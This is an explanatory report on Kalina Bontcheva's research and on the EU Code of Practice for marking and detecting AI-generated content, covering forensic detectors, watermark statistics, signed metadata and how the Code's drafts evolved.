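# Kalina Bontcheva on marking, watermarking and detecting AI-generated content

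## Who is Kalina Bontcheva, and where are their views set out?

Kalina Bontcheva is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who builds software for finding and checking disinformation online. They also chaired the working group that wrote the European Union's voluntary rules on marking AI-generated content, which the European Commission published in June 2026. Both jobs deal with the problem that people struggle to tell AI-generated pictures, voices and text from authentic material. To find out where a picture came from, people therefore need either a signal that the generator left in it or software that can judge the picture without one.

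Bontcheva works in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. According to a biography from EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, Bontcheva leads Sheffield's Natural Language Processing Group and is a visiting senior researcher at Bulgaria's Big Data for Smart Society Institute, known as GATE. From 2014 to 2016 they led PHEME, one of the first EU projects to study how computers could detect and track disinformation online. They then had leading roles in WeVerify, which ended in November 2021, and in its successor, vera.ai. Bontcheva has also advised the British government. The University of Sheffield's *Professor in Text Analytics Awarded Membership to DCMS College of Experts* announced their three-year place on a panel of 49 experts serving the department then responsible for digital policy.

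The project closest to the subject of marking is vera.ai, short for "VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence". It ran on EU funding from September 2022 to September 2025, and EU DisinfoLab, one of the partners, describes Bontcheva as its scientific director. The teams built tools for journalists and fact-checkers who have to verify text, images, video and sound, so Bontcheva approached marking from the perspective of the people who would have to read the marks. Some of these tools went into the InVID-WeVerify plugin, a browser extension that had more than 100,000 users when Bontcheva, Papadopoulous and colleagues (2024) described it in the white paper *Generative AI and Disinformation*. Journalists can use the plugin to split a suspicious video into key frames and send those to image search engines, which often turn up older, reused footage. Sheffield wrote the component that reads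 words inside pictures, such as the text on a protest banner. Bontcheva also co-wrote a report on the tools from late in the project, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025).

### The documents, and who wrote them

The earliest source is an interview Bontcheva gave alone, *A scientist's opinion* (Ignatidou, 2019). They described deepfakes as artificial images and videos that look credible, "are harder for citizens to verify" and can make a politician appear to have said something they did not say. In their longest answer, Bontcheva said they wanted social media platforms to open data on elections and other contested topics to all researchers and to journalists, including posts and accounts the platforms had since removed, much as libraries keep old newspapers. The interview did not cover how a generator might mark its own output.

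Bontcheva edited the February 2024 white paper and wrote it with twelve co-authors from universities, research institutes, companies and the news organisations Agence France-Presse and Deutsche Welle. Four EU-funded projects, including vera.ai, paid for the work. They set out to explain what generative AI can do for people who spread disinformation, what AI can do to detect it, and which ethical and legal problems follow. They also explain why the question of origin had become urgent. Fact-checkers used to trace a picture back to its source and compare the two, but a generated picture has no source to find.

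The authors write as "we" throughout the white paper, and the table of contents assigns no chapter to a named person. Some chapters plainly draw on the expertise of particular authors. The pages on synthetic speech, for example, rest partly on studies by Luca Cuccovillo of the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology. As editor, Bontcheva put their name to the whole paper, including the finding that no universal detector yet existed, but that does not mean Bontcheva worked out each claim personally.

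On 27 June 2024 Bontcheva gave an online talk for EU DisinfoLab, which published a recording. According to the abstract, the talk covered "the challenges and opportunities presented by generative AI" in producing, spreading and detecting disinformation. The white paper's introduction ends with almost the same words, so the talk probably presented that work.

Other first-person statements on marking and detection from 2023 to 2026 are scarce. Sheffield's notice about the government panel quotes Bontcheva only on being pleased to join. When the drafting groups reported to members of the European Parliament on 4 February 2026, the Parliament's account credited "representatives of the working groups". Dino Pedreschi, one of Bontcheva's two vice-chairs, did comment personally on the finished rules. In the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*, Pedreschi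 hoped that many companies would adopt them and that it would become easier to recognise whether online content was made by humans or AI. Bontcheva may well share that hope, but Pedreschi's comment doesn't establish that they do.

The remaining documents all relate to the drafting of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code). Luca Bertuzzi reported the appointment of the chairs on 5 November 2025, in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*. The first draft of the Code appeared in December 2025 and the second in March 2026. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The same six names appear on the cover of all three versions.

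### How the Code came about

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's AI Act, appointed the six as independent experts and divided them between two working groups. Bontcheva chaired Working Group 1, on marking and detection, with Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired Working Group 2, on the visible labelling of deepfakes and certain published text, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. Bertuzzi noted that technologists led the group on technical solutions, while specialists in media studies and law led the other.

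The experts began with 187 written submissions to a public consultation, according to the joint introduction by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues to the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The European Commission's web page, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, gives the number of participants as "over 187", but the chairs' figure is more precise and dates from the time. Three workshops followed on 17 and 18 November 2025. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) lists AI providers, makers of marking and detection tools, industry associations, civil society groups and academics among those attending. Bontcheva's group discussed which techniques were feasible, how well they worked and whether they could operate together.

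The first draft was published about a month later, and the chairs openly acknowledged that it was thin because they had not had time for detailed proposals. Working Group 1 still wanted advice on how to mark software code and very short texts, how to handle voice assistants and AI agents, and how providers might build a shared tool for checking marks. Participants had until 23 January 2026 to reply. Another round of meetings followed the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* describes these meetings as feeding into the final text. According to the University of Pisa, the whole effort took eight months and involved more than 200 stakeholders, along with representatives of all 27 member states.

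The chairs' comments on their own task matter most for understanding what Bontcheva thinks. In the introduction to the first draft, they conceded that consensus "might not be possible on all aspects" and said that they had tried "to strike a balance between conflicting views". They also said they were bound by the wording of the AI Act. They could not settle questions about the law's scope and key definitions, because the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on those.

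A rule in the Code is therefore weak evidence of what Bontcheva would have chosen alone. For example, in the first draft Working Group 1 required providers to keep a record of their outputs wherever other marks fell short, so that people could look up a suspicious item later. The group made this optional in the final Code. Bontcheva's name is on both versions, which shows that they were willing to put each forward as a workable way of meeting the law. But the texts don't show whether they favoured the stricter rule and gave way, or doubted it from the start. It is safest to cite the rules on marking as the work of Working Group 1 and the white paper's findings as the work of its thirteen authors, since only the 2019 interview and the 2024 talk are Bontcheva's alone.

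### What the law asks for

The Code is meant to help companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies or bodies that offer generative AI systems, to ensure that their systems' audio, image, video and text outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A machine-readable mark is one that software can detect, whether or not a person can notice it.

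The technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues spell out what each adjective means in practice:

- **Effective**: people can get at the result of a check and understand it. The working group attached no numerical score to this and called for an assessment with users.
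- **Interoperable**: checking works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each of them uses.
- **Robust**: the mark still works after ordinary handling such as compression, cropping or a screenshot, and the provider has tested it against deliberate attacks.
- **Reliable**: the check separates the system's output from other content accurately, with few errors. One error to avoid is the false positive, in which a detector wrongly reports authentic content as AI-generated.

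The closing phrase of Article 50(2), on feasibility, requires providers to take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty therefore depends on what engineers can do at the time, and will become stricter as techniques improve, even if the wording stays the same. The phrase also leaves room for argument over what is feasible today.

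Article 50(4) places a separate duty on the deployer, the person or body that uses the system. Suppose a news site uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a flood in a Sofia metro station that has never flooded. The company behind the generator, as the provider, must put a machine-readable mark in the picture, and the news site, as the deployer, must visibly tell its readers that AI made it. The picture counts as a deepfake even though nobody's face is in it, because the Act's definition covers places and events as well as people. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a lighter form of disclosure.

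These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market before that date had a transition period until 2 December 2026, which has now ended. Companies and other bodies can choose to sign the Code, which gives these signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with their legal duties. According to the Code's opening pages, however, adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. The University of Pisa reported that OpenAI announced its support for the Code on 11 June 2026, the day after its publication.

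### Four techniques and one picture

The picture of the flooded station can also help distinguish the four techniques that recur in Bontcheva's work and in the Code. They differ in what the provider adds to the file and what a checker later reads from it.

**Signed metadata** is information stored in the same file as the image. The provider attaches a short record that AI generated the image, adds the time if the system knows it, and cryptographically signs the record with a secret key. Checking software reads the record and tests the signature. If someone has changed "AI-generated" to "photograph", the test fails. The pixels are unchanged, so a copy of only the pixels, such as a screenshot, does not include the record.

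A **watermark** is a pattern in an image's pixels, too faint to see, that the provider adds while the system is generating the image or just afterwards. A matching detector then looks for the pattern. Because the watermark is part of the image, it can remain when the image is copied into a new file with no metadata. But a detector generally recognises only the watermark it was built for, so the person checking has to know whose detector to try.

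In **fingerprinting**, the provider computes a compact numerical summary of a picture and stores it in a database, without adding anything to the file. Someone who later finds the picture online can have their copy summarised in the same way and compared with the stored summaries. The method tolerates some alteration, since a cropped or recompressed copy should still produce a similar summary. **Logging** is a cruder method in which the provider keeps an exact copy of the output, usually text, and searches for it. Both checks depend on the provider having kept its database.

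**Forensic detection** software examines only the picture itself, looking for statistical traces that generators tend to leave and cameras do not, and estimates whether AI made it. It needs no mark, database or cooperation from the company behind the generator, so it may be the only one of the four methods a fact-checker can use when the system's makers ignore the law or somebody has removed the picture's marks.

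## How well can software recognise AI-generated content that carries no mark?

Suppose a fact-checker receives a copy of the flooded metro station picture that has lost both its signed metadata and its watermark. Forensic detection can give them a useful hint, but it isn't reliable enough to settle whether the picture is AI-generated. The white paper took roughly this view in February 2024, as did Working Group 1 in June 2026. Text detectors improved a good deal between those dates, though mostly on the kinds of text they had been trained on.

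### Images and video

Most image detectors are neural networks that learn from large collections of real and fake examples to pick up traces that people would not notice. In the white paper, Bontcheva and colleagues reproduced an illustration by Corvi and colleagues of these traces for ten recent image generators. Corvi and colleagues used image residuals, the faint noise left over when software subtracts the visible content from a picture. They converted the residuals into a map of frequencies, which revealed the artefacts that each generator had introduced.

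Because these traces differ between generators, a network trained to spot one generator's images may miss another's. According to the white paper, most detectors could not yet recognise images from several recent tools, including Adobe Firefly, and a universal detector was "still not possible". Verification systems instead used several specialised detectors, each built for one type of generator. Developers have to add a detector whenever a new type appears, so fakes from the newest tools can circulate before there is a detector for them.

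Detectors are also much less reliable on heavily compressed or low-quality files, which are common online, and newer file formats such as .webp can make an existing detector obsolete. Long high-definition videos take a great deal of computing power to analyse. These are serious weaknesses for fact-checkers, who often receive a picture only after many people have copied and shared it.

The authors were more hopeful about a method from vera.ai that checks videos of a particular person. The software compares the face and voice in a suspicious video with about ten minutes of authentic footage of that person, and developers don't have to retrain it for each new person. It suits people who are often filmed, such as a prime minister who appears on television every week, but it can't help with images that show no one, such as a picture of an empty, flooded station.

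### False positives and the liar's dividend

Even a detector with low error rates can produce many false positives. If 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of AI-made images and wrongly flags 5% of authentic ones will flag 90 AI-made images and 45 of the 900 authentic ones. One in three of its 135 flags will be wrong.

A third of the flags in the first batch are wrong because authentic images outnumber AI-made ones by nine to one. If half of the 1,000 images were AI-made, the same detector would produce 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so only one flag in 19 would be wrong. A fact-checker therefore needs some idea of how common AI-made images are in the material before interpreting a flag. Even in the first batch, a flag raises the chance that an image is AI-made from 10% to 67%, which is a good reason to investigate further but not enough to publish a verdict.

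Bontcheva and colleagues called false positives a key issue because journalists and fact-checkers stop trusting a tool that makes them, and because they feed the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss real evidence as fake. In the white paper's two examples of this, Tesla's lawyers argued in court that a video of Elon Musk was a deepfake, and a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel and several Facebook pages claimed that an official photograph of Bulgaria's prime minister at the European Parliament was fake. The white paper does not mention a faulty detector in either case, but if a well-known tool had wrongly flagged the photograph, the people spreading the claim would have had apparent scientific support.

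### Audio

The white paper described the detection of synthetic speech as a young field. Research and funding accelerated only after synthetic voices had become good enough to pose a public risk, and in early 2024 there were only three widely used public datasets for training and testing detectors. The paper called for many more recordings of real speech, collected in line with the EU's data protection law. Without them, it warned, European researchers might spend most of their time copying existing speech generators to produce data, leaving little time to improve detection.

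They also wanted a balance in how much researchers publish about a detector, because full details let others check and improve it but also help attackers get around it. They did not specify which details to withhold. They also gave no overall accuracy figure for audio, so it is hard to tell how far audio detection lagged behind image detection.

### Text

Bontcheva and colleagues cited research in which readers distinguished AI-generated text from human writing only slightly better than chance. Bontcheva's team thought detectors could identify long AI-generated texts, such as news articles and blogs, "with high precision", but performance dropped sharply on short social media posts. Most developers had trained and tested their detectors only on English, so AI-generated text in other languages went largely undetected. Deliberate disguise or human editing could also defeat a detector. In work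 from vera.ai, both readers and trained detectors missed some AI-generated disinformation.

The white paper's claims about language rely on *MULTITuDE*, a benchmark by Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023). Bontcheva was not an author, but Ivan Srba of Slovakia's Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies co-wrote both documents. The researchers collected 7,992 human-written news articles in 11 languages, including Czech, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. They then had eight language models, including GPT-4, generate another 66,089 texts from the headlines.

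The team compared three kinds of detector. They tested two commercial services, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, whose inner workings are secret. They also tested six statistical methods, which use a language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is and need little or no training. The third kind, fine-tuned detectors, are language models trained further on labelled examples of human and AI text. The team made 315 of these from seven base models, using training texts in English, Spanish, Russian or all three.

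The table gives results for four of the detectors across all 11 languages. The last column is the macro F1 score, which is the average of a detector's F1 scores for the human and AI classes. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns a text to that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | AI texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged | Macro F1 |
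|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned detector (mDeBERTa) | 3.5% | 26.1% | 0.85 |
| DetectGPT (statistical) | 0% | 100% | 0.47 |
| ZeroGPT (commercial) | 57.0% | 16.8% | 0.43 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 93.8% | 2.3% | 0.16 |

DetectGPT labelled every text as AI-written. It was right 89% of the time only because 89% of the test texts were AI-written, so its accuracy was misleading. The best fine-tuned detector was far better, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human articles. Macko and colleagues concluded that such detectors could not reliably identify AI text.

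This finding is hard to reconcile with the white paper's phrase "high precision". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how many of the texts are AI-generated. In the test collection, AI texts outnumbered human ones by eight to one, so about 97% of the best detector's flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 articles with only 100 from AI, the same error rates would produce 96 correct flags and 235 wrong ones. Users can reduce the wrong flags by raising the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more AI text.

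The benchmark gives firmer support to the white paper's warning about English. Detectors trained only on English averaged 0.93 on English texts and 0.69 on the other ten languages, with a low of 0.54 on Arabic. Training on Spanish worked better than training on English even for German and Dutch texts, though both languages are more closely related to English. Detectors trained on English, Spanish and Russian together averaged at least 0.77 in every language.

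### Which limits still hold for text?

Researchers at the Kempelen Institute went on to test short posts. For *MultiSocial* (2024), Macko, Kopal and colleagues gathered about 58,000 human-written posts and messages in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven language models paraphrase them. The median length ranged from nine words on Discord to 18 on Twitter and WhatsApp.

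They scored detectors by the chance that a random AI text gets a higher rating than a random human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best ready-made detector scored 0.76. The best of those the team had trained on such posts scored 0.98 overall and 0.99 in Bulgarian, the language of a country that the white paper described as especially vulnerable to disinformation. Short length was therefore less of an obstacle than the white paper suggested, provided that developers train detectors on the right material. That condition is quite strict, since detectors trained on Discord messages averaged only 0.82 on Twitter posts, while those trained on Twitter averaged 0.98.

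The language gap has also narrowed where training data exist. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, studied seven Central European languages, including Polish, Hungarian and Slovenian. They described existing detectors as "almost unusable" outside English, but found that training on five of the region's languages raised the average score to 0.97. Training on a combination of languages generally worked better than training on one. Translating a text into English first made detection worse in earlier studies that they reviewed.

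Unfamiliar text remains the hardest problem. In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) trained detectors on a wide variety of texts, including some that software had disguised. They compared how much AI text each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The best detector overall caught 98% of AI-written news articles and 84% of AI-written social media posts, both from collections like those in its training data. It caught 52% of the AI text in a mixture of largely unfamiliar material from more than 75 generators.

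The researchers also tested a detector trained on less varied data. It did slightly better on the familiar news and posts, at 99% and 89%, but at the same false-positive rate it detected none of the AI-generated text in the unfamiliar mixture. A detector can therefore score highly on familiar data and fail completely on other data, much as the image detectors in the white paper failed on Firefly. The tests also used old generators, including GPT-3.5 and Vicuna in MultiSocial, and today's models may well be harder to detect.

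False positives are also a problem when detectors are used on real disinformation. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as AI-written only if one detector was completely certain and the other did not completely disagree. On labelled test posts, this rule wrongly flagged 1.1% of human texts and missed half of the AI ones. It flagged 0.93% of the fact-checked posts from 2021 and 2.15% of those from 2024.

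The researchers assumed that at least 93% of these flags were correct, but they had measured that figure on collections in which AI wrote about half or more of the texts. If AI wrote only 2% of posts, 10,000 posts would contain 200 AI-written ones. The rule would catch about 100 of these and wrongly flag about 106 human posts. Many of the flags from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, may therefore be false positives. Macko and colleagues accepted that false positives or machine translation could explain flags from earlier years. The rise since 2021 is good evidence that AI-written disinformation has grown, but the exact share is much less certain.

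### How the Code came to treat forensic detection as optional

These later studies cover only text. The Code contains a more recent judgement on pictures, video and sound, which Working Group 1 reached after initially asking more of companies. Under the first draft, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *EU AI Act* (2025), model providers' detectors should also catch synthetic content that carried no mark. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* adds that the draft encouraged collaboration on shared forensic detectors.

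The second draft, which Bontcheva and colleagues released in March 2026, made forensic detection an "optional supplementary measure". Signatories could offer it for content whose marks someone had removed or that the provider had been unable to mark. The draft still encouraged signatories to work with the Commission, national authorities and researchers on detectors for the models available on the EU market. Signatories that offered a forensic detector had to meet the same quality criteria as for marks.

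In the final text, Bontcheva and colleagues kept the option but weakened it further. The measure now covers only content whose marks someone has stripped, and it drops the call to develop detectors together. A signatory need only make its "best efforts" to match the state of the art, and may limit the results to verified experts, such as journalists and fact-checkers. The working group explained that forensic detectors "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. That also explains the lower standard, since a company that volunteered a detector under the second draft would have promised more than any existing detector could deliver.

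The reason for the earlier change, from expected to optional, is less clear. In their introduction to the second draft, the chairs said they had made parts of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. They did not name forensic detection as an example, but it fits that description, because Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their outputs and make them detectable, and marks alone can do both. The chairs mentioned written feedback from hundreds of participants but did not say who had asked for which change, so it is impossible to tell whether companies' objections played a part.

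The working group did not think the technology was ready to satisfy a legal duty, even though the Code would require much less than a universal detector. Each signatory would only have to recognise the output of its own system, from which it can generate as many training examples as it likes. The white paper described this kind of specialised detector as the most practical in 2024. Even if every signatory offered one, fact-checkers would still need other tools for content from companies that have not signed.

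### What the white paper's authors wanted done

Bontcheva and colleagues expected a "perpetual race" between generators and detectors, so they wanted continuous research funding. They complained that companies were investing billions in language models while EU and national funders could barely afford tens of millions for research against disinformation. Short, separate projects made the shortage worse, because each team had to build its own tools for collecting and cleaning data. Bontcheva and colleagues urged research groups to share open-source tools and compete less over who had the best model.

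They also asked the EU to pay for training data in all its languages. People would have to label some of the texts by hand, and the data would need to cover different topics, lengths, genres and periods. The later results from MultiSocial and CEAID support this request, since suitable training data made a large difference in both. Adding languages won't solve the problem of new generators, so researchers would also have to keep adding fresh examples.

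Social media platforms already hold much of the material researchers need. Their moderators label harmful posts every day, but the platforms do not share those labels. The authors acknowledged that platforms had begun to share some data under EU rules, but wanted much more. They objected in particular to Meta's proposed "clean room", a sealed environment for working with data, because researchers need to be able to use the detectors they train elsewhere.

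Their "Big Ask" was a shared European computing centre for AI, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Training a modern detector can require hundreds of powerful processors, which researchers in smaller countries such as Bulgaria and Romania can rarely afford. Some shared computing already exists. Macko and colleagues got access to Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, through the EU's joint supercomputing programme for their 2025 work on robustness. But the white paper called for a permanent and much larger facility for researchers across Europe.

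## Which marks should AI providers add, and how robust are they?

Bontcheva's main publications from before November 2025 hardly address this question. In the white paper, Bontcheva and colleagues discussed neither watermarks nor C2PA, an open industry standard for signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. They came closest in the pages on audio, where they asked for research on "content provenance analysis", or checking claims about where content came from and how people have processed it. EU DisinfoLab's summary of the 2024 talk does not mention marking either. Bontcheva may have discussed marks elsewhere, but Bontcheva's earliest detailed proposals seem to be those made with Working Group 1.

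### Why one mark is not enough

The group's central claim is that, in most cases, no single marking technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require signatories of the final Code to put both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio, video, and text contained in a file such as a PDF or Word document.

Suppose the generator has put both marks in the picture of the flooded metro station. A reader takes a screenshot of the picture on the news site and sends it to a friend. The screenshot has lost the signed metadata, but the provider's detector has a good chance of finding the watermark.

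A watermark alone would also leave gaps. Anyone can read standard metadata with ordinary software, but the friend may not know which company's watermark detector to try. A watermark can also survive an edit that changes the picture's meaning. If someone changes the sign on the platform so that the flood appears to be in Bucharest, the watermark may still identify the picture as the provider's work. The original metadata would reveal the change because its signature would no longer match the picture.

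That safeguard fails if the person who changed the sign also removed the metadata. The only remaining mark would then link the provider to an altered version of the picture its system made. Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, describes the same gap for text in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study written for the European Commission. Puccetti concludes that combining a watermark with C2PA does not fully remove the weaknesses of either.

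Two marks are still better than one. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues said that the public consultation and the experts had recommended this layered approach most. Both drafts stated that no single technique was enough, but the final text limits this claim to "most cases", especially content that can spread online. One mark is now enough for a generator built into a physical product that is mainly for instruction, as long as its output cannot leave the product.

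Signatories may also replace the two marks with one or more other techniques if they can prove that these work at least as well. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues wanted independently verified benchmarks as proof. Under the final Code, a company can rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities may review, until recognised benchmarks exist. This makes it easier to introduce a better technique, but outsiders may have little basis for judging whether it is better.

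### Where does C2PA fit in?

None of the three versions names C2PA in its rules on marking. But the final Code requires signatories to follow established standards or best practices for metadata so that anyone can read it, and C2PA is one such standard. The working group noted that signed metadata was the only type of mark that already had such shared standards.

A C2PA record can state that AI made a document and name the generator. According to Puccetti, it also contains a hash and a digital signature. The hash is a short code that software computes from the content. Even a tiny change to the content produces a different code, so a checker can tell whether the record belongs to this exact version of the document. The signature shows who issued the record.

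The Code requires less information than C2PA metadata can hold. The signed metadata must state whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage providers to add the names of their company and the AI system. Because the Code does not prescribe C2PA, a provider could use another established standard, or switch to a better one later.

### Why does the length of a text matter?

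Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, consists of plain characters with no file to hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Providers must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 150 words in English. Shorter texts are exempt because the working group judges that current techniques often cannot mark them with even basic reliability. The group expects the threshold to fall as techniques improve.

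The boundary between text in a container and free-form text is not entirely clear. The Code's glossary gives text in an HTML file as an example of the first, but text shown on a website as an example of the second. Websites are made of HTML files, so a provider may not know which rule applies to an article that its system writes for the web.

The Code does not prescribe a method, but the "green list" watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 illustrates why short texts are difficult. Before the model generates each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The model can still produce a red token when the sentence needs one, so readers should not notice anything odd.

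A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in a human-written text will be green by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from this with the formula

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. A z of 0 is exactly what chance predicts, and higher values are harder to explain by luck. The table shows what happens when 60% of the tokens are green. The last column gives the false-alarm rate, the approximate chance that a human-written text of the same length would score at least as high.

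| Tokens | Green tokens | z | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | 8%, or 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | 0.2%, or 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | about 1 in 8 billion |

The share of green tokens is the same in every row, but that share is less likely to occur by chance in a longer text. Even at 200 tokens, a detector that flagged every text with a z of 2.8 or more would wrongly flag about 23 of every 10,000 human-written texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with very many users may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. A text with 60% green tokens would have to be about 565 tokens long to meet that standard.

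A stronger preference for green tokens reduces the length of text needed for detection. In an example from Puccetti, a watermarked passage about turtles had 72 green tokens out of 100. This gave a z-score of 4.4, which a human-written text would reach by chance only about once in 185,000 cases. An unmarked passage on the same subject had 51 green tokens out of 91 and a z-score of 1.15. Some methods can work with even less text. Puccetti cites experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which detectors recognised marked texts of only 35 tokens, even after random edits replaced up to half of them.

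The working group's threshold looks cautious beside that result, but the result depended heavily on how freely the model could choose its words. A model has far fewer ways to write a working line of software than to describe a turtle, so 200 tokens of code may hold a much weaker watermark than 200 tokens of news. The first draft of the Code included a request for advice on marking software, but the final version has no separate rule for it. Under the second draft, providers were to measure how accuracy varied with a text's entropy (roughly, how unpredictable its words are), while the final version refers more loosely to "diversity".

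The exemption for short texts covers much of what fact-checkers see. On every platform in the MultiSocial collection, the median post had at most 18 words. A network of automated accounts could publish thousands of AI-written posts, none of which would need a watermark. But a strict rule for posts this short would mostly have produced unreliable marks.

### What became optional or disappeared?

Working Group 1 began with a longer list of duties than it kept. The table compares five measures across the three versions.

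| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| History of how content was made and edited | Required where technically possible | Optional | Optional |
| Tool for adding a visible label | Required, and on by default | Optional | Optional |
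| Signed certificate for plain text | Required | Optional | Dropped |

As with forensic detection, the chairs did not explain each change or report what companies and civil society groups had argued about it, but the drafts contain clues about the practical objections.

In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues noted privacy, security and cost issues with fingerprinting and logging, and the difficulty of running such systems at a large scale. A log of everything a chatbot writes could reveal a great deal about its users, including journalists and their sources. Under the final Code, keeping records is optional and is not enough on its own to comply. Providers that keep them must limit them to outputs, let users control what is stored and delete the records once they have served their purpose.

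Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ordinary watermarks are fragile in such models, because the software that adds them is separate from the weights and users can leave it out. In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues wanted developers to train the mark into the model. But they conceded in the glossary that the security of such a mark was "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also gets, at least implicitly, the key that protects the mark.

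These marks are weak but can still be useful. Puccetti reports that one team could detect a model's output after marking only 5% of its training text, and another after marking only 1%. The signal is weaker than an ordinary watermark and needs longer texts. Further training can remove it, but most users do not have the powerful hardware this requires. Puccetti recommended such marks for open-weight models. The final Code encourages developers to add model-level watermarks but has no specific rule for open weights, and of all the changes, this one probably left the largest gap. A company that builds a service on an open-weight model must still mark the service's output, but someone who runs the model privately may well produce unmarked content.

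The change to provenance history affects how much a checker can learn about a partly authentic picture. Suppose an editor opens a real photograph of the dry station in an AI tool, crops it and has the tool add the water. The first draft would have required a record of both steps, if technically possible. Under the final Code, the metadata need only record that AI manipulated the picture. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to specify what kind of change the AI made. Providers must also make their best efforts to keep any metadata already in the photograph.

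The rules on visible labels changed less than it appears from the table. Under the first draft, an image generator would have labelled the flood picture unless the news site turned the label off. Now the provider might not offer a labelling tool, but the news site is still legally required to label the picture.

### What must the marks withstand?

In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues list the everyday changes that signatories' marks should survive. Some alter the content in place, such as compressing it, applying filters, taking a screenshot, converting the file format or replacing a few words. Others shift or rearrange it, such as cropping, rotating, changing the pitch of a voice, paraphrasing, or translating into another language and back. The marks should also survive when someone prints and scans a page, films a screen or records sound from a loudspeaker. Someone checking a picture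 might blur people's faces for privacy before uploading it, so detectors must handle that too.

Providers must separately test their marks against people who try to remove them, alter them or copy them onto other content. A copied mark could make a real photograph look AI-generated. Signatories also promise not to sell or advertise tools meant to get around the marks.

Although the list is thorough, the standard is loose. The marks need to survive only "to the extent technically feasible", and the working group set no maximum error rate. Signatories decide which attacks are realistic and run their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist, so two companies could both report robust watermarks after tests of very different difficulty.

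Signatories also have to meet the requirements with all their marks combined, not with each one separately. This is sensible for the flood picture, where the metadata doesn't need to survive a screenshot if the watermark does. But a chatbot's answer usually has only a watermark, so the watermark alone has to survive paraphrasing and translation.

### Does the evidence support these demands?

For text, the evidence supports the working group's claim that no single technique is enough. In a study finished in January 2026, between the first and second drafts, Puccetti compared watermarks, marks built into models, metadata, logging and forensic detection. Each came close to meeting some of the legal requirements, but none met them all. The ratings are Puccetti's own judgements based on published research, not the results of new tests on commercial systems.

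Signed metadata was the most accurate and the hardest to forge, but any change to the text made it invalid. Watermarks survived changes to a moderate number of words in a text of about 200 words. Logging did slightly better, because a search of the provider's records can still find a partly rewritten text. The study therefore offers some support for the first draft's approach to logging, particularly for free-form text, where the Code requires no second mark. Puccetti suggested logging as a possible supplement for general-purpose text generators, but did not rate how much each technique would intrude on users' privacy.

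Puccetti describes robustness and reliability as "inherently in opposition". If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can change what the text means and leave the mark in place, so that the provider appears responsible for words its system never wrote. A mark that breaks at the slightest edit avoids this, but is easy to lose. Puccetti's definition of reliability includes how hard a mark is to forge, which the Code treats as part of robustness.

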